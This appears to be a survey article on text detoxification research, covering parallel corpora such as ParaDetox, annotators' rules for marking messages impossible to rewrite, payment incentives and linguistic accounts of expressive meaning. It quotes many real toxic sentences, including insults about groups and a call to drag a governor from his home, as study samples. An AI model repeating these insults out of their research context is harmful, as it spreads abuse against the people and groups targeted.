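# Toxic messages that cannot be detoxified without changing what they say

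## Rewriting toxic text and the messages that resist it

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic, keeps its content and reads fluently. Given "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason", a detoxification program should return something like "what a bad excuse for a reason". This example comes from PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), the web page of a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same toxic sentences.

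Researchers treat rewriting toxic text as a form of text style transfer, which changes a text's style, such as its formality or politeness, but keeps its content. The dataset paper *SynthDetoxM* (2025) is one of many works that classify it this way. Classifying it this way means assuming that toxicity is a matter of style and can be removed without changing what the text says. That is true of much abusive writing, but other messages are toxic because of what they say. A toxic message is non-detoxifiable if every non-toxic rewrite would change its meaning.

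### The three requirements

*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) requires a rewrite to have a neutral style, save the meaningful content "as much as possible", and be at least as fluent as the original. This fluency standard is fairly low because most of the originals are social media posts. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) therefore allowed rewrites to contain minor mistakes.

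Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting all three in one sentence is hard. A program can keep all of the content and fluency by returning its input unchanged, or avoid toxicity entirely by answering every insult with "hello". Deleting the swear words often works, but it fails on the comment that the economies of Venezuela, Iraq and others are "still shit". Without its last word, the sentence breaks off at "still", and the reader no longer learns what the writer thought of those economies. A message is non-detoxifiable when no rewrite can both remove the toxicity and keep the content.

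Some messages have no valid rewrite if content preservation strictly requires a rewrite to mean the same as the original. If the content only has to be preserved "as much as possible", every message has a valid rewrite by definition, because the best available rewrite counts however little of the message it keeps.

Projects also differ in how far a rewrite may move from the original wording. Annotators of the Tatar corpus in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) made as few changes as they could and recorded whether they had deleted the toxic word or reworded the sentence. For *AraDetox*, a collection of Arabic posts, El-Haj (2026) accepted complete rewording as long as it kept the claim, stance, target and intent. Minimal editing gives annotators fewer ways to rewrite a difficult sentence, so one project could fail to detoxify a message that another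 could rewrite.

### Why rewrite instead of delete

Most platforms block abusive posts, and most research on toxic language has focused on detecting it. Detection naturally leads to deletion, which discards whatever else the message contained. For example, one commenter wrote that only massive and sustained public pressure would get "these b*stards to act". Deleting the comment would remove a political opinion along with the insult, while replacing "these b*stards" with "them" would keep the opinion.

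Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, gave two reasons for rewriting offensive posts. A reader may want to know what a post says without reading the abuse. A writer about to post something offensive may think again if the software warns that it will block the post and offers a polite version that can be posted immediately.

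An unfaithful rewrite does more damage when it replaces the message readers see than when it is only suggested to the writer. The writer can reject a suggestion that no longer says what they meant. Readers who see only the rewritten version cannot know what the original said, and its author may never learn that the words changed.

### Parallel corpora

A parallel detoxification corpus is a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with non-toxic rewrites. In one pair from the first such corpus, "so why would anyone believe this moron?" becomes "so why would anyone believe this person?". With enough pairs, it is straightforward to train a model to predict the rewrite word by word from the toxic sentence. Training adjusts the model's predictions towards the version that a person wrote.

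Melnyk and colleagues had no pairs of offensive sentences and inoffensive rewrites to train on, because none existed in 2018. They had two large, unmatched collections of offensive and inoffensive sentences from Twitter and Reddit, so they trained their model on indirect signals. A classifier judged whether the output looked inoffensive, and a second pass turned the output back into offensive language, which should recover the original sentence if the content had survived. Neither signal gave the model an example of a good rewrite for a particular sentence. The system often used a stock replacement, which produced lines such as "what big century are you living in?".

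Parallel data for detoxification is scarce because people seldom post an insult together with its polite equivalent. Other kinds of rewriting have existing sources. Successive translations of the Bible give researchers the same verses in several styles, and Wikipedia's edit history contains biased sentences next to their neutral corrections. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) therefore paid crowd workers to write the polite versions, collecting one to three rewrites for each of some 12,000 English sentences. Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko applied the method to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) added German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, and the 2025 competition covered fifteen languages.

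Language models now write much of this data too. El-Haj used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 84,000 rewrites of 10,500 Arabic posts, in Modern Standard Arabic and three regional varieties.

A corpus that pairs toxic messages with rewrites leaves out any message without a rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues let their workers answer that they could not rewrite a sentence, and chose to exclude sentences with offensive content from the finished dataset. This is reasonable if the aim is to collect good rewrites. But when a model learns only from such pairs, every toxic input in its training data has an acceptable output, and nothing in the data indicates that an input might not have one.

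### Posts and model outputs

Rewriting is applied to what people post, which is the older setting, and to what a language model has already produced. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (Njeh, Nakouri and Jaafar, 2025) uses a tool to score a chatbot's answers for toxicity and for signs that a user has got the chatbot to ignore its safety rules. A small separate model then corrects the answers that fail. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) uses one language model for the whole process. The model compares each word it generates with its own list of warning words. If a word matches, the model checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it before continuing. The original and rewritten sentences then become training pairs, which teach the model to prefer the cleaner version from the start.

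Preserving content matters less when the toxic text is a chatbot's reply than when it is a person's post, because the reply usually expresses nobody's considered view. The user mostly wants a decent answer to the question, so a fresh answer will often do as well as a faithful rewrite. Njeh and colleagues trained their correcting model on pairs of replies to the same user, one that human raters had rejected and one that they had chosen. The chosen reply need not paraphrase the rejected one. Preserving content matters more when a user asks a chatbot to translate or summarise somebody else's abusive letter, because a person wrote the content and the user may badly need to know what it was.

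*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes another use, rewriting toxic passages in training text before a model learns from them.

The two main settings share tools as well as methods. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built a scoring service named Perspective API to help websites keep their comment sections civil. Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were also using it to evaluate their models' output. Zhang and colleagues count an output as toxic when its Perspective score is above 50%. The service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so later work will need another way to measure toxicity.

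### What counts as toxic

Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation, according to the forum software project Discourse's notes on a plugin. This defines toxicity by its effect on a reader, so it can cover both an obscene aside and a politely worded statement of contempt.

Many detoxification corpora use a much narrower definition. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues address only vulgar or profane language. They allow the underlying message to be hostile, but exclude profound insults and hatred of a person or group. PAN's task page limits the competition to sentences that contain both obscene or rude words and some "meaningful neutral content". It excludes sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group with no neutral content.

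PAN classes all of the excluded types as "implicit" toxicity, including open hatred of a group. Njeh and colleagues similarly say that explicit toxicity consists of bad or inappropriate words, while implicit toxicity includes harmful meanings about people. In this literature, "implicit" often means that the offence lies in the message rather than the vocabulary, even if the writer states the message plainly.

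How often a non-detoxifiable message can turn up depends largely on how narrowly toxicity is defined. If toxic means rude wording around an acceptable message, nearly every toxic message has a rewrite, because the corpus builders selected messages of that kind. Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko describe their task as paraphrasing from a rude style to a neutral one, and say that a text with an inherently toxic message can hardly be paraphrased without changing its meaning. They think covering racism or sarcasm would require a more sophisticated definition of the task.

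Other projects define toxicity broadly but still require the rewrite to keep the same meaning. El-Haj instructed the two language models to remove profanity, insults, slurs, dehumanising language, discriminatory expressions and threats, and to preserve meaning, target, stance, sentiment and communicative intent. The prompt in *Text Detoxification* (2025) goes further and requires the model to remove hatred, intimidation, politically sensitive material and even impolite expressions while keeping the original viewpoint and emotional tone. A model can probably follow such instructions in full when rewriting a rude complaint about a bus service. But if a message consists of a threat, the instructions contradict each other, because removing the threat also removes the intent that the model must preserve.

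Annotators still encounter difficult messages even under a narrow definition, because corpus builders often take their toxic sentences from datasets that other researchers assembled to study hate speech. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues used three German sources, one of which supplied only posts that two experts had both classed as hate speech. The Italian data for the 2025 competition drew on tweets from two earlier projects, one about misogyny and one about hostility to gay and transgender people. Filtering removed some unsuitable posts, but annotators still had to decide for each sentence whether there was anything to rewrite.

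### Two messages and one in between

One example in the multilingual corpus pairs "What a f**k is this about?" with the rewrite "What is this about?". The same answer would fit both questions. The rewrite loses some irritation, which the annotators evidently treated as manner rather than content.

Some messages claim only that a group of people is worthless. Removing the derogation from such a message leaves only the name of the group. Logacheva and colleagues asked workers to detoxify a real sentence of this kind, "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives", and none of those who tried could do it. The sentence contains no swear word to delete. Two possible replacements are acceptable to post, but both change the claim. A person could accept "Some feminists find family life difficult" and still reject the original. "I disagree with feminism" is an opinion about a doctrine and makes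 no claim about anyone's fitness as a mother.

Researchers who build these datasets broadly agree that such messages exist. The overview of the 2025 competition describes some sentences as inherently toxic and impossible to detoxify without drastically changing their content. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a parallel corpus built from hate speech, also acknowledges that some toxic texts have no non-toxic version with the same meaning.

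They agree less about which messages cannot be detoxified. El-Haj rewrites the Arabic insult "No, you are the dog, you pig" as a statement that the other person is the one behaving unacceptably, and holds that this preserves the criticism. A stricter reader could object that the original is only abuse and mentions no behaviour, so the rewrite adds an accusation.

In cases like this, an annotator may have marked a message as impossible to rewrite because it really can't be detoxified without changing what it says, because the annotator applied a strict rule, or because they ran out of ideas. How common these messages are also matters, since a cruder response is more acceptable in a system where they make up one in a thousand posts than in one where they appear all day.

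A rewriter given such a message could refuse, warn the user, soften the text, pass it on unchanged or rewrite it anyway. El-Haj cautions that automatic detoxification can weaken a speaker's intended stance and remove important evidence of abuse. Someone who receives a threat rewritten as a mild complaint has lost information they may need.

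## How annotators mark a message as impossible to rewrite

Most rules for marking a message as non-detoxifiable go back to *ParaDetox*, a 2022 English corpus that Logacheva and colleagues collected from paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. In the first task, workers rewrote toxic sentences or answered that they could not. In two further tasks, workers checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning and removed the toxicity. Later projects changed who made the decision and which reasons they could give, so the label means different things in different corpora.

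### From toxic sentence to accepted rewrite

Logacheva and colleagues started with comments from Reddit, Twitter and Jigsaw's public datasets. They kept short sentences that a classifier had labeled toxic with a confidence above 0.8. The classifier sometimes mislabeled harmless sentences, so some of these reached the workers.

Three workers received each sentence, with instructions to remove the offence and keep the meaning. Below the box for the new text was an alternative, "I can't rewrite the text". A worker who chose it could add a reason:

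- the text is meaningless
- the text is not offensive
- removing the offence will change the meaning
- other, with a space to explain.

All of these are "cannot rewrite" answers, or skips for short. Only the answer that removing the offence will change the meaning marks a message as non-detoxifiable.

Logacheva and colleagues expected many poor rewrites if workers had to rewrite every sentence, so they gave workers the option to decline. They give "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" as an example of a sentence that is offensive in content as well as form. Workers also needed the option for harmless sentences, which are best left unchanged, because Logacheva and colleagues banned workers who submitted a copy of the input.

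In the content check, workers saw the original beside the rewrite and said whether the two meant the same thing. In the toxicity check, they saw only the rewrite and said whether it contained offences or swear words. Three to five workers judged each item. Logacheva and colleagues combined the workers' answers with the Dawid-Skene method, which gives more weight to workers who usually agree with the others, and kept only results with confidence above 90%.

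The only check on a skip was whether another of the original workers had skipped the same sentence. Nobody asked a fresh group of workers whether the sentence really had no acceptable rewrite.

A sentence could also drop out of the corpus even if no worker skipped it, because none of its rewrites passed the checks with enough confidence. A sentence's absence from *ParaDetox* is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought it impossible to detoxify.

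### What the payment rule rewarded

Logacheva and colleagues paid workers $0.02 for a page of five sentences. They paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a skip only if at least one other worker skipped the same sentence. As they describe the rule, the workers' reasons did not have to match, so two workers could both be paid for skipping a sentence that one thought harmless and the other thought too hateful to detoxify.

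A worker who wanted to be paid had to compare the chance that a rewrite would pass with the chance that another worker would skip. If each of the other two workers skips independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of them skips is 1 − (1 − q)².

- If q is 30%, a skip earns the payment 51% of the time. Skipping is the better bet unless the worker's rewrite has more than a 51% chance of passing both checks.
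- If q is 5%, a skip earns the payment only about 10% of the time, and almost any serious attempt at a rewrite is the better bet.

The rule should reduce skips on sentences that look easy and increase them on sentences that look hard. The effect also reinforces itself, because the more a worker expects others to skip, the better skipping pays.

Annotators had a further reason to skip, because a skip takes a click or two, while a rewrite takes thought and typing and pays the same fraction of a cent. Rewriting was also risky, since Logacheva and colleagues report that only a small share of the rewrites they collected were of high quality. The rule probably increased the number of skips, mostly on difficult sentences that a patient writer might have rewritten acceptably.

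The opposite error is also possible. A worker who correctly sees that an ordinary-looking sentence has no faithful rewrite earns nothing if the other two workers submit rewrites anyway. Logacheva and colleagues did not vary the payment, so the size of either effect cannot be estimated from their data.

They also banned workers who skipped ten pages in a row. This seems to be a weak limit on "cannot rewrite" answers at best, because ten pages hold fifty sentences and a worker could avoid the ban by rewriting about one in fifty.

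The ban probably did not apply to "cannot rewrite" answers. Dementieva and colleagues' *MultiParaDetox*, which extended the method to other languages, includes a screenshot of the Spanish task. It shows a "Skip" button for the whole page, separate from the "cannot be rewritten" box under each sentence. If the English page had the same layout, the ban applied to people who skipped entire pages.

### Harmless, unintelligible and toxic in content

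The "cannot rewrite" answer covers sentences that have little in common. Some are harmless and need no rewrite, some are unintelligible and have no clear content to preserve, and others have a clear meaning that is itself toxic.

An appendix to the *ParaDetox* paper lists 33 sentences that no worker who tried could detoxify, eleven under each of three headings. "Ignorant to me means without knowledge" is listed under "No toxicity"; the classifier presumably flagged it because of the word "ignorant". "Dont dumb as in dead dummy" is under "Unclear content", and "Lying anti american muslim mouthpiece" is under "Toxic content".

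The project also released its "cannot rewrite" sentences as a separate dataset of about 12,000 entries. Its developers suggest on their web page, *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, that others could use these sentences to train a classifier that recognises whether a sentence can be detoxified. The dataset uses the same three categories:

- Non-toxic sentences may be negative but contain no obscene or rude words.
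- Sentences with toxic content may be sarcastic, passive-aggressive or otherwise insulting, and removing the insult would change the meaning dramatically.
- Unclear sentences consist only of obscenities, random words or some other jumble that hides the main content.

Annotators could select several reasons for one sentence, so the categories overlap. For example, "If by christian you mean hypocrites" fits the definition of non-toxic because it contains no obscene word, but it also fits the definition of toxic content because its whole point is an insult. The appendix puts it under toxic content. Anyone who trains a classifier on the dataset has to decide how to handle sentences with both labels.

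The categories also differ slightly from what the workers selected. A worker who chose "removing the offence will change the meaning" was judging the effect of a rewrite, whereas "toxic content" describes the text itself. A text can have toxic content and still have a rewrite that somebody would accept.

### Entries that look misfiled

Several sentences in the appendix seem to be under the wrong heading. "You have to be a complete idiot to be supporting the gop ticket" comes from an entry under "Unclear content", but it clearly means that people who vote Republican are idiots. "That guy knew how to kill commies like nobodys business!" is under the same heading and is just as easy to understand.

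The "No toxicity" list includes the insult "you people complete lack morals". It has no swear word, so it meets the dataset's narrow definition of non-toxic. But "we are country of losers and abusers" has no swear word either and is listed under "Toxic content", so it is hard to find a rule that would separate the two.

Other entries under "Toxic content" may not belong there, for different reasons. One is a long string of obscenities aimed at "you", which would count as unclear under the dataset's definitions because it contains little else. Another, "as anyone with half a brain would do", could be rewritten as "as any sensible person would do", which seems to keep most of what the writer meant, including the hint that people who disagree are not sensible.

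The released dataset contains more sentences that look rewritable. One commenter complained that "lockheed wants canada to buy its crap". Changing "crap" to "poor products" would keep the complaint and the low opinion of the goods. Another wrote that "clicking on the link to this story makes me feel stupid", which may insult the story's author but nobody else. The dataset also includes "white people can be deported too", which could be a threat, a joke or a plain statement of law, depending on the comment it answered.

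Some of these entries may come from workers' mistakes or vague categories. Missing context probably explains others, since workers saw single sentences without the conversation around them. The payment rule didn't discourage wrong reasons, because workers earned the same amount for a skip whichever reason they chose.

### The same option in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish

*MultiParaDetox* kept the four reasons for its Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish workers. But the written instructions told workers to choose "the text cannot be rewritten" if a text was not offensive or rude. They did not mention toxic messages whose meaning would change if rewritten, a reason that appeared only among the answer options in the task. Workers who relied on the instructions could easily conclude that every offensive sentence needed a rewrite.

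Dementieva and colleagues also removed some impossible cases before workers saw them, by accepting a sentence only if toxic keywords made up less than half of it. This filter catches strings of swear words but misses hateful claims made in ordinary vocabulary. It also misses some plain insults. One of the five sentences in the Spanish screenshot, written in capital letters, does nothing but insult the reader.

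The settings in that screenshot show two workers per sentence, while the English project used three. If the payment rule stayed the same, payment for a skip depended on only one other worker also skipping. If each worker has a 30% chance of skipping, the chance of being paid for a skip falls from 51% with three workers to 30% with two, so Spanish workers would have had less reason to skip than English ones.

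RUSSE-2022, a competition in detoxifying Russian text, used the same sequence of rewriting, content check and toxicity check on Toloka. According to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), its data include only rewrites that passed both checks with at least 90% agreement. This threshold doesn't apply to sentences that workers declined to rewrite. Workers could evidently decline sentences, because the project's web page also lists a released dataset of Russian sentences for which the rewriting task had a negative result.

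### Experts who discard comments

Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) had three expert sociolinguists rewrite Reddit comments that moderators had removed for *APPDIA*. The experts discarded a comment if it was already inoffensive or if they could not make it inoffensive "without altering the original intent". They earned $30 an hour whatever they decided, so they had no financial reason to guess what a colleague would do.

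Before discarding a comment, the experts had to try two kinds of edit. They first tried a local change, such as deleting or replacing an offensive word. If that was impossible or left the comment offensive, they paraphrased it more heavily. Heavy paraphrase saves comments that a stricter annotator would discard. For example, one commenter wrote that protesters should drag "DeathSantis", a hostile nickname for the Florida governor Ron DeSantis, out of his home for a public trial. The experts' version says that peaceful protest won't work and that protesters "should go for a public trial". It removes the call to drag him from his home, and may also lose the commenter's original intent.

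Under the *APPDIA* rule, experts discarded both harmless comments and comments that could not be detoxified. *ParaDetox*, by contrast, let workers record which of the two they thought a message was.

### One annotator, a vote or a model

The later multilingual corpora relied mostly on small teams of native speakers. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams adapted the *ParaDetox* tasks for the first competition. Their overview of the 2025 competition adds the rules for six more languages. The table covers the languages whose teams described a specific way of deciding what to rewrite.

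| Language | Who decided | Options or grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | One of three annotators | Neutral; toxic and rewritable; toxic and not rewritable |
| Amharic | One of two annotators | Detoxifiable; non-detoxifiable, with a reason |
| Arabic | Majority vote of the annotators | Detoxifiable or not |
| German | One of two annotators | Rewrite or skip |
| Hindi and Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English) | One researcher, before rewriting began | Detoxifiable or non-detoxifiable |
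| French | A language model, before a person rewrote anything | Suitable for detoxification or not |
| Italian | A toxicity filter, then three annotators who all had to agree | Include or leave out |
| Japanese | One doctoral student | Omit if the whole text is toxic, or if none of it is |

The Chinese design separates harmless sentences from non-detoxifiable ones more clearly than any other design here. Annotators chose one of the three options before anyone attempted a rewrite. If a second annotator later rejected a rewrite, the team tried again. But the published overview combines the harmless and non-detoxifiable sentences into a single remainder of 349, so readers cannot tell how many there were of each.

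Amharic annotators who marked a tweet as non-detoxifiable had to say whether it was hate speech, normal speech or impossible to decide. "Normal speech" covers harmless tweets, but "hate speech" is a less exact match for non-detoxifiable content, because a personal insult may be impossible to detoxify even if it doesn't express hatred of a group. The tweets also came from older datasets in which annotators had labelled them "offensive" rather than "hate", so an annotator who chose "hate speech" was disagreeing with the earlier label.

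For Arabic, the team voted on whether a sentence could be detoxified and whether the rewrite was appropriate. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* reports two annotators per sentence in its text but three in its summary table. The difference matters because a third annotator can break a tie. The Arabic corpus is the only one of these corpora whose builders describe a vote on whether a sentence could be detoxified.

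For German and Hindi, one person could rule out a rewrite without a vote. Each German sentence went to one of two annotators, and if that annotator saw no way to rewrite it, the other did not try. For Hindi, one researcher sorted the posts, and two other people rewrote the ones the researcher marked as detoxifiable. The researcher had to predict whether a rewrite was possible before anyone attempted one, and the annotators had no chance to correct a prediction that was too pessimistic. The Hindi team had also left out every post that its source dataset labelled as hate speech, so the researcher probably saw fewer hateful claims than the German annotators did.

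Annotators on these teams had little financial reason to skip messages. The German and Chinese annotators earned €20 an hour, and annotators could pause and had no daily quota. The teams' decisions don't involve the guessing that the *ParaDetox* payment rule encouraged, but most of them reflect only one person's opinion.

### The languages added in 2025

The organisers of the 2025 competition told each team to delete toxic words only when no neutral wording would do. According to Dementieva and colleagues, annotators could still skip a text that they could not rewrite in a non-toxic way. An annotator would therefore try rephrasing first, then deletion, and skip the text only if both failed. Since deletion nearly always produces some kind of rewrite, this order should reduce the number of skips.

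In several of the new languages, though, a filter removed difficult messages before an annotator could judge them. The French team used the language model Llama 3.1 to select sentences that could be detoxified, and annotators saw only those. The Italian team used Perspective scores to drop tweets that were too mild or too severe. Severity is a rough guide to whether a message can be detoxified, because a furious complaint about a train can score very high and still be easy to rewrite.

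The Japanese rule is to omit a sentence if "the whole text is toxic", which is different from asking whether detoxifying it would change its meaning. The *ParaDetox* workers could not detoxify the claim that feminists can't be good mothers, even though most of its words are ordinary. "F\*\*\* off" is entirely toxic, but the *APPDIA* experts rewrote it as "Please go away".

The Hinglish researcher stopped once he had found 600 posts that could be detoxified. The posts he had not reached have no label, so counting them as non-detoxifiable would be wrong.

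For Hebrew, a language model drafted the rewrites and people corrected them. Annotators who are asked to improve a finished draft may be less likely to consider whether the sentence should be rewritten at all. Tatar annotators checked each text for toxicity, rewrote the toxic ones and then validated each other's work.

The newer Tatar corpus, from 2026, follows the same guidelines, with two annotators and a moderator. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* reports no category for sentences that the annotators could not rewrite. The same team's prompt does not allow language models to decline to rewrite a sentence. If a sentence consists only of meaningless swearing, the model must return "the shortest and emotionally closest phrase".

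### No published agreement on the label

The *ParaDetox* and *APPDIA* papers, and those on the multilingual corpora, do not report how often two people working independently both call the same toxic message non-detoxifiable.

The agreement figures in this literature all concern finished rewrites, so they would not include a sentence that an annotator had declined to rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues measured how much assessors agreed on the quality of detoxification programs' output. In *MultiParaDetox*, annotators judged whether finished pairs met the requirements of the task. The Hebrew team compared the wording of two annotators' corrections.

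Atwell and colleagues say they could not calculate agreement between their experts because the task was open-ended. This is a fair point about rewriting, since two good rewrites of one comment may share few words. But discarding a comment is a yes-or-no choice, so agreement on it is easy to calculate whenever two experts judge the same comments.

Some projects probably have the data to calculate how often annotators agreed that a sentence could not be rewritten. Three *ParaDetox* workers judged each sentence, and Logacheva and colleagues had to compare their skips to pay them. The Amharic team ran a pilot in which three annotators worked on 125 tweets, and the Arabic team must have counted votes. The German and Hindi teams would need new annotation, because only one person decided on each sentence.

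An agreement figure from *ParaDetox* would need careful reading, because the payment rule rewarded workers for skipping the same sentences as others. It would also have to compare their reasons for skipping. Two workers might both skip "you people complete lack morals" but disagree about whether it is toxic, one skipping it because it seems harmless and the other because the insult is the whole message.

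## What it means to keep the meaning

Two annotators who disagree about whether a sentence has a non-toxic rewrite may agree completely about what the sentence means. They may differ only over how much of that meaning a rewrite has to keep. The usual argument that some messages have no detoxified version passes over this question:

1. A detoxified text must be non-toxic and must keep the meaning of the original.
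2. In some messages, the toxic element is part of the meaning.
3. Every non-toxic rewrite of such a message therefore changes its meaning, so the message has no detoxified version.

Logacheva and colleagues discuss a comment that calls Wikipedia "nothing but a bunch of American racists". They argue that detoxifying it would inevitably lead to "a substantial change of sense" because its content is offensive.

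The conclusion follows only if "meaning" covers the same things in both premises. If it covers everything a reader learns from the words, including the writer's mood, then the toxic element is part of the meaning of almost every toxic message. The argument would then rule out a rewrite of "the police dont have time for this crap", but *ParaDetox* contains one, "The police have no time for this." If "meaning" covers only the main claim, the argument still holds, but for far fewer messages. The word "substantial" suggests that Logacheva and colleagues would accept a small change in meaning, which the first premise, read strictly, does not allow.

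### The claim and the attitude

At-issue content is the main claim of a sentence, which a hearer can directly deny. Expressive content is the attitude that a word displays apart from that claim, such as the anger in a swear word. The linguist Potts (2003) developed this contrast in his dissertation. *Expressives and argument extension* (Orlando and Lo Guercio, 2022) applies it to the sentence "That's fantastic f\*\*\*ing news!". The at-issue content is that the news is fantastic, but the sentence also conveys that the speaker is in a heightened emotional state.

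We can separate the two by looking at what a denial rejects. Someone who answers "No, that's false" to the comment about the police means that the police do have time, and has not denied that the writer is annoyed. *Expressives and the limits of compositionality* (Potts, 2013) gives a similar example. One person claims to have seen another's "f\*\*\*ing dog" in the park, and the owner replies that this is impossible because the poor thing died last week. The owner rejects the sighting but does not respond to the swearing. An ordinary adjective, however, can become part of what a reply claims. If one person says they saw "a shaggy dog" and another replies "I did too", the second person has also claimed to have seen a shaggy dog.

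According to Cabanes-Calabuig, one property Potts attributes to expressives, such as swear words, is independence, which means that a speaker can remove an expressive without affecting the descriptive content. If that is right, deleting a swear word is a faithful way to detoxify many messages. Some of the figures in *ParaDetox* fit this. Comments from the Jigsaw datasets were the hardest to rewrite, and deleting or replacing common swear words made up only about 3% of workers' edits to them, compared with more than a fifth for both Reddit and Twitter. The Jigsaw comments may have differed in other ways too, though.

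Deletion fails when the swear word is part of the main claim, as in "he hasn't done sh\*t for palestine", where "sh\*t" means "anything". Logacheva and colleagues took 200 sentences that all had an acceptable human rewrite and ran them through a program that only deletes swear words. Assessors judged that the program kept the content in 44.5% of cases, compared with 92.5% for a model trained on *ParaDetox*. Some of the failures were probably ungrammatical sentences whose point a reader could still guess. Even so, a rewriter has to check whether a swear word carries part of the meaning before deleting it.

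Expressive content is also hard to keep even when someone tries, because it is often unclear what the attitude is or what it concerns. Potts notes that "Sam bought that damn bike" could express frustration at wasted money or excitement at the chance to ride an expensive bike. Orlando and Lo Guercio imagine a man who leaves a bank and, when his business partner asks whether they got the money, answers "Start the damn car". He is angry at the bank or about the refused loan, not at the car, but a worker who saw only his answer could not know this.

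One *ParaDetox* worker kept some of a message's attitude by stating the writer's feeling. The writer had complained about a broken computer and phone and ended by swearing, which the worker replaced with "So disappointed!". The replacement tells readers roughly how the writer felt, but it is milder than the swearing, and the worker had to guess at the feeling.

Potts writes in *The expressive dimension* that speakers are "invariably hard-pressed to articulate what they mean" by words like "damn" and "bastard". *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) argues against using difficulty of paraphrase as a test for types of meaning. People also struggle to paraphrase "the" and "but". An annotator who can't find a paraphrase has shown that a rewrite is hard to find, but not that none exists or that the toxic part has a special kind of meaning that no other words could carry.

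### What the writer is doing

A rewrite can keep the topic and most of the words but change what the writer is doing. Illocutionary force is the act a person performs in saying something, such as ordering, threatening or asserting. The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the idea in lectures at Harvard in 1955. Someone who asks "Is there any salt?" at dinner is making a request, even though the sentence is grammatically a question.

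*ParaDetox* includes three rewrites of "delete the page and shut up". "Delete the page and stay silent" keeps both orders. "Delete the page" drops the order to shut up, and "please delete the page" drops it too and turns the remaining order into a polite request. In another pair, "i hope they beat each other silly" became "I think they beat each other", which replaces a wish with a belief about what happened. All four rewrites passed the workers' content check.

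The denial test does not catch changes like these, because "that's false" is not a sensible reply to an order or a wish. Catching them requires a separate check of whether the rewrite is still an order, a promise or a threat. This check matters most for threats, where the act of threatening is usually what makes the message toxic.

Austin also distinguished the act from its effect on the hearer, such as frightening or persuading them. Detoxification is supposed to change the effect on readers without changing the act. Perspective defines toxicity by this effect, so a high score doesn't establish the second premise, that the toxic element is part of the meaning. The wording alone could produce the same effect.

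### Insults that name and insults that describe

Two sentences in *ParaDetox* suggest that a rewriter may be able to remove an insult that names someone, but not one that is the predicate, the part of the sentence that says something about them. Workers accepted "some people" in place of "some idiots" in a sentence about national sovereignty, where the insult names the people the sentence is about. They marked "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" as impossible to detoxify, and there the insult is the predicate.

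Research on insults gives this rule some support. Sander (2024), in *What a jerk!*, compares "That bastard Kaplan was promoted" with "Kaplan is a bastard". Negating the first sentence leaves the contempt in place ("That bastard Kaplan was not promoted"), but negating the second removes it. Saab (2022), in *Introducing expressives through equations*, finds the same pattern in Spanish. The insult in "el idiota de Andrés" ("that idiot Andrés") adds an attitude but no claim, whereas in "Andrés is an idiot" it is part of the claim. On Saab's account, whether a word is expressive depends partly on the grammar around it.

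The denial test gives the same result. Someone who replies "That's false" to "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" would normally mean that nobody has stopped believing in it. If they gave the same reply to "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise", they would be rejecting the insult itself.

But the corpus contains exceptions in both directions.

| Original | What the insult does | Workers' response |
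|---|---|---|
| "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty" | Names | "Some people no longer believe in national sovereignty" |
| "i didnt vote for the liar" | Names | "I didn't vote for him" |
| "only idiots would take politcal cues from facebook" | Names | "only naive people would take political cues from Facebook" |
| "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise" | Predicate | Marked impossible |
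| "xman is either an idiot or a psychopath or maybe both" | Predicate | Marked impossible |
| "you are a chicken sh\*t coward" | Predicate | "you are not brave" |
| "when it comes to prehistoric life, you guys are idiots" | Predicate | "you guys are not so smart" |

The insult is the predicate in the "coward" and "prehistoric life" sentences, yet workers rewrote them by substituting a milder criticism of the same kind. A model trained on the corpus learned to do the same, turning "your types of examples are idiotic" into "Your types of examples are not good".

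These rewrites make a weaker claim that the original implies. A coward is not brave, so anyone who accepts the original should also accept the rewrite, but plenty of people are not especially brave without being cowards. Whether the rewrite is close enough depends on how much weakening the annotator will allow.

The Facebook sentence is an exception of the opposite kind. "Idiots" is the subject, so under the rule "people" should be able to replace it, but "only people would take political cues from Facebook" is absurd. The original meant that doing so is a sign of stupidity, so the worker had to find another word for "idiots". Similarly, deleting "stupid" from "our voters vote in some stupid people" would reduce it to a statement that voters elect people, with no complaint about whom they elect.

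The linguists' examples are mostly about a particular person, such as Kaplan or Andrés, whom listeners can identify without the insult. In "only idiots would", the insult determines which people the sentence is about. "Some idiots" can be read either way. It could mean that, among people who are idiots, some have lost faith in sovereignty, but it more naturally means that some people have, and that the writer considers them idiots for it.

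A writer may also only be reporting someone else's insult. In one sentence that a worker declined to rewrite, the writer asks what people think about "tillerson calling his boss a effing moron". The question is about the insult, so a rewrite in which Tillerson calls his boss "unwise" would make it inaccurate.

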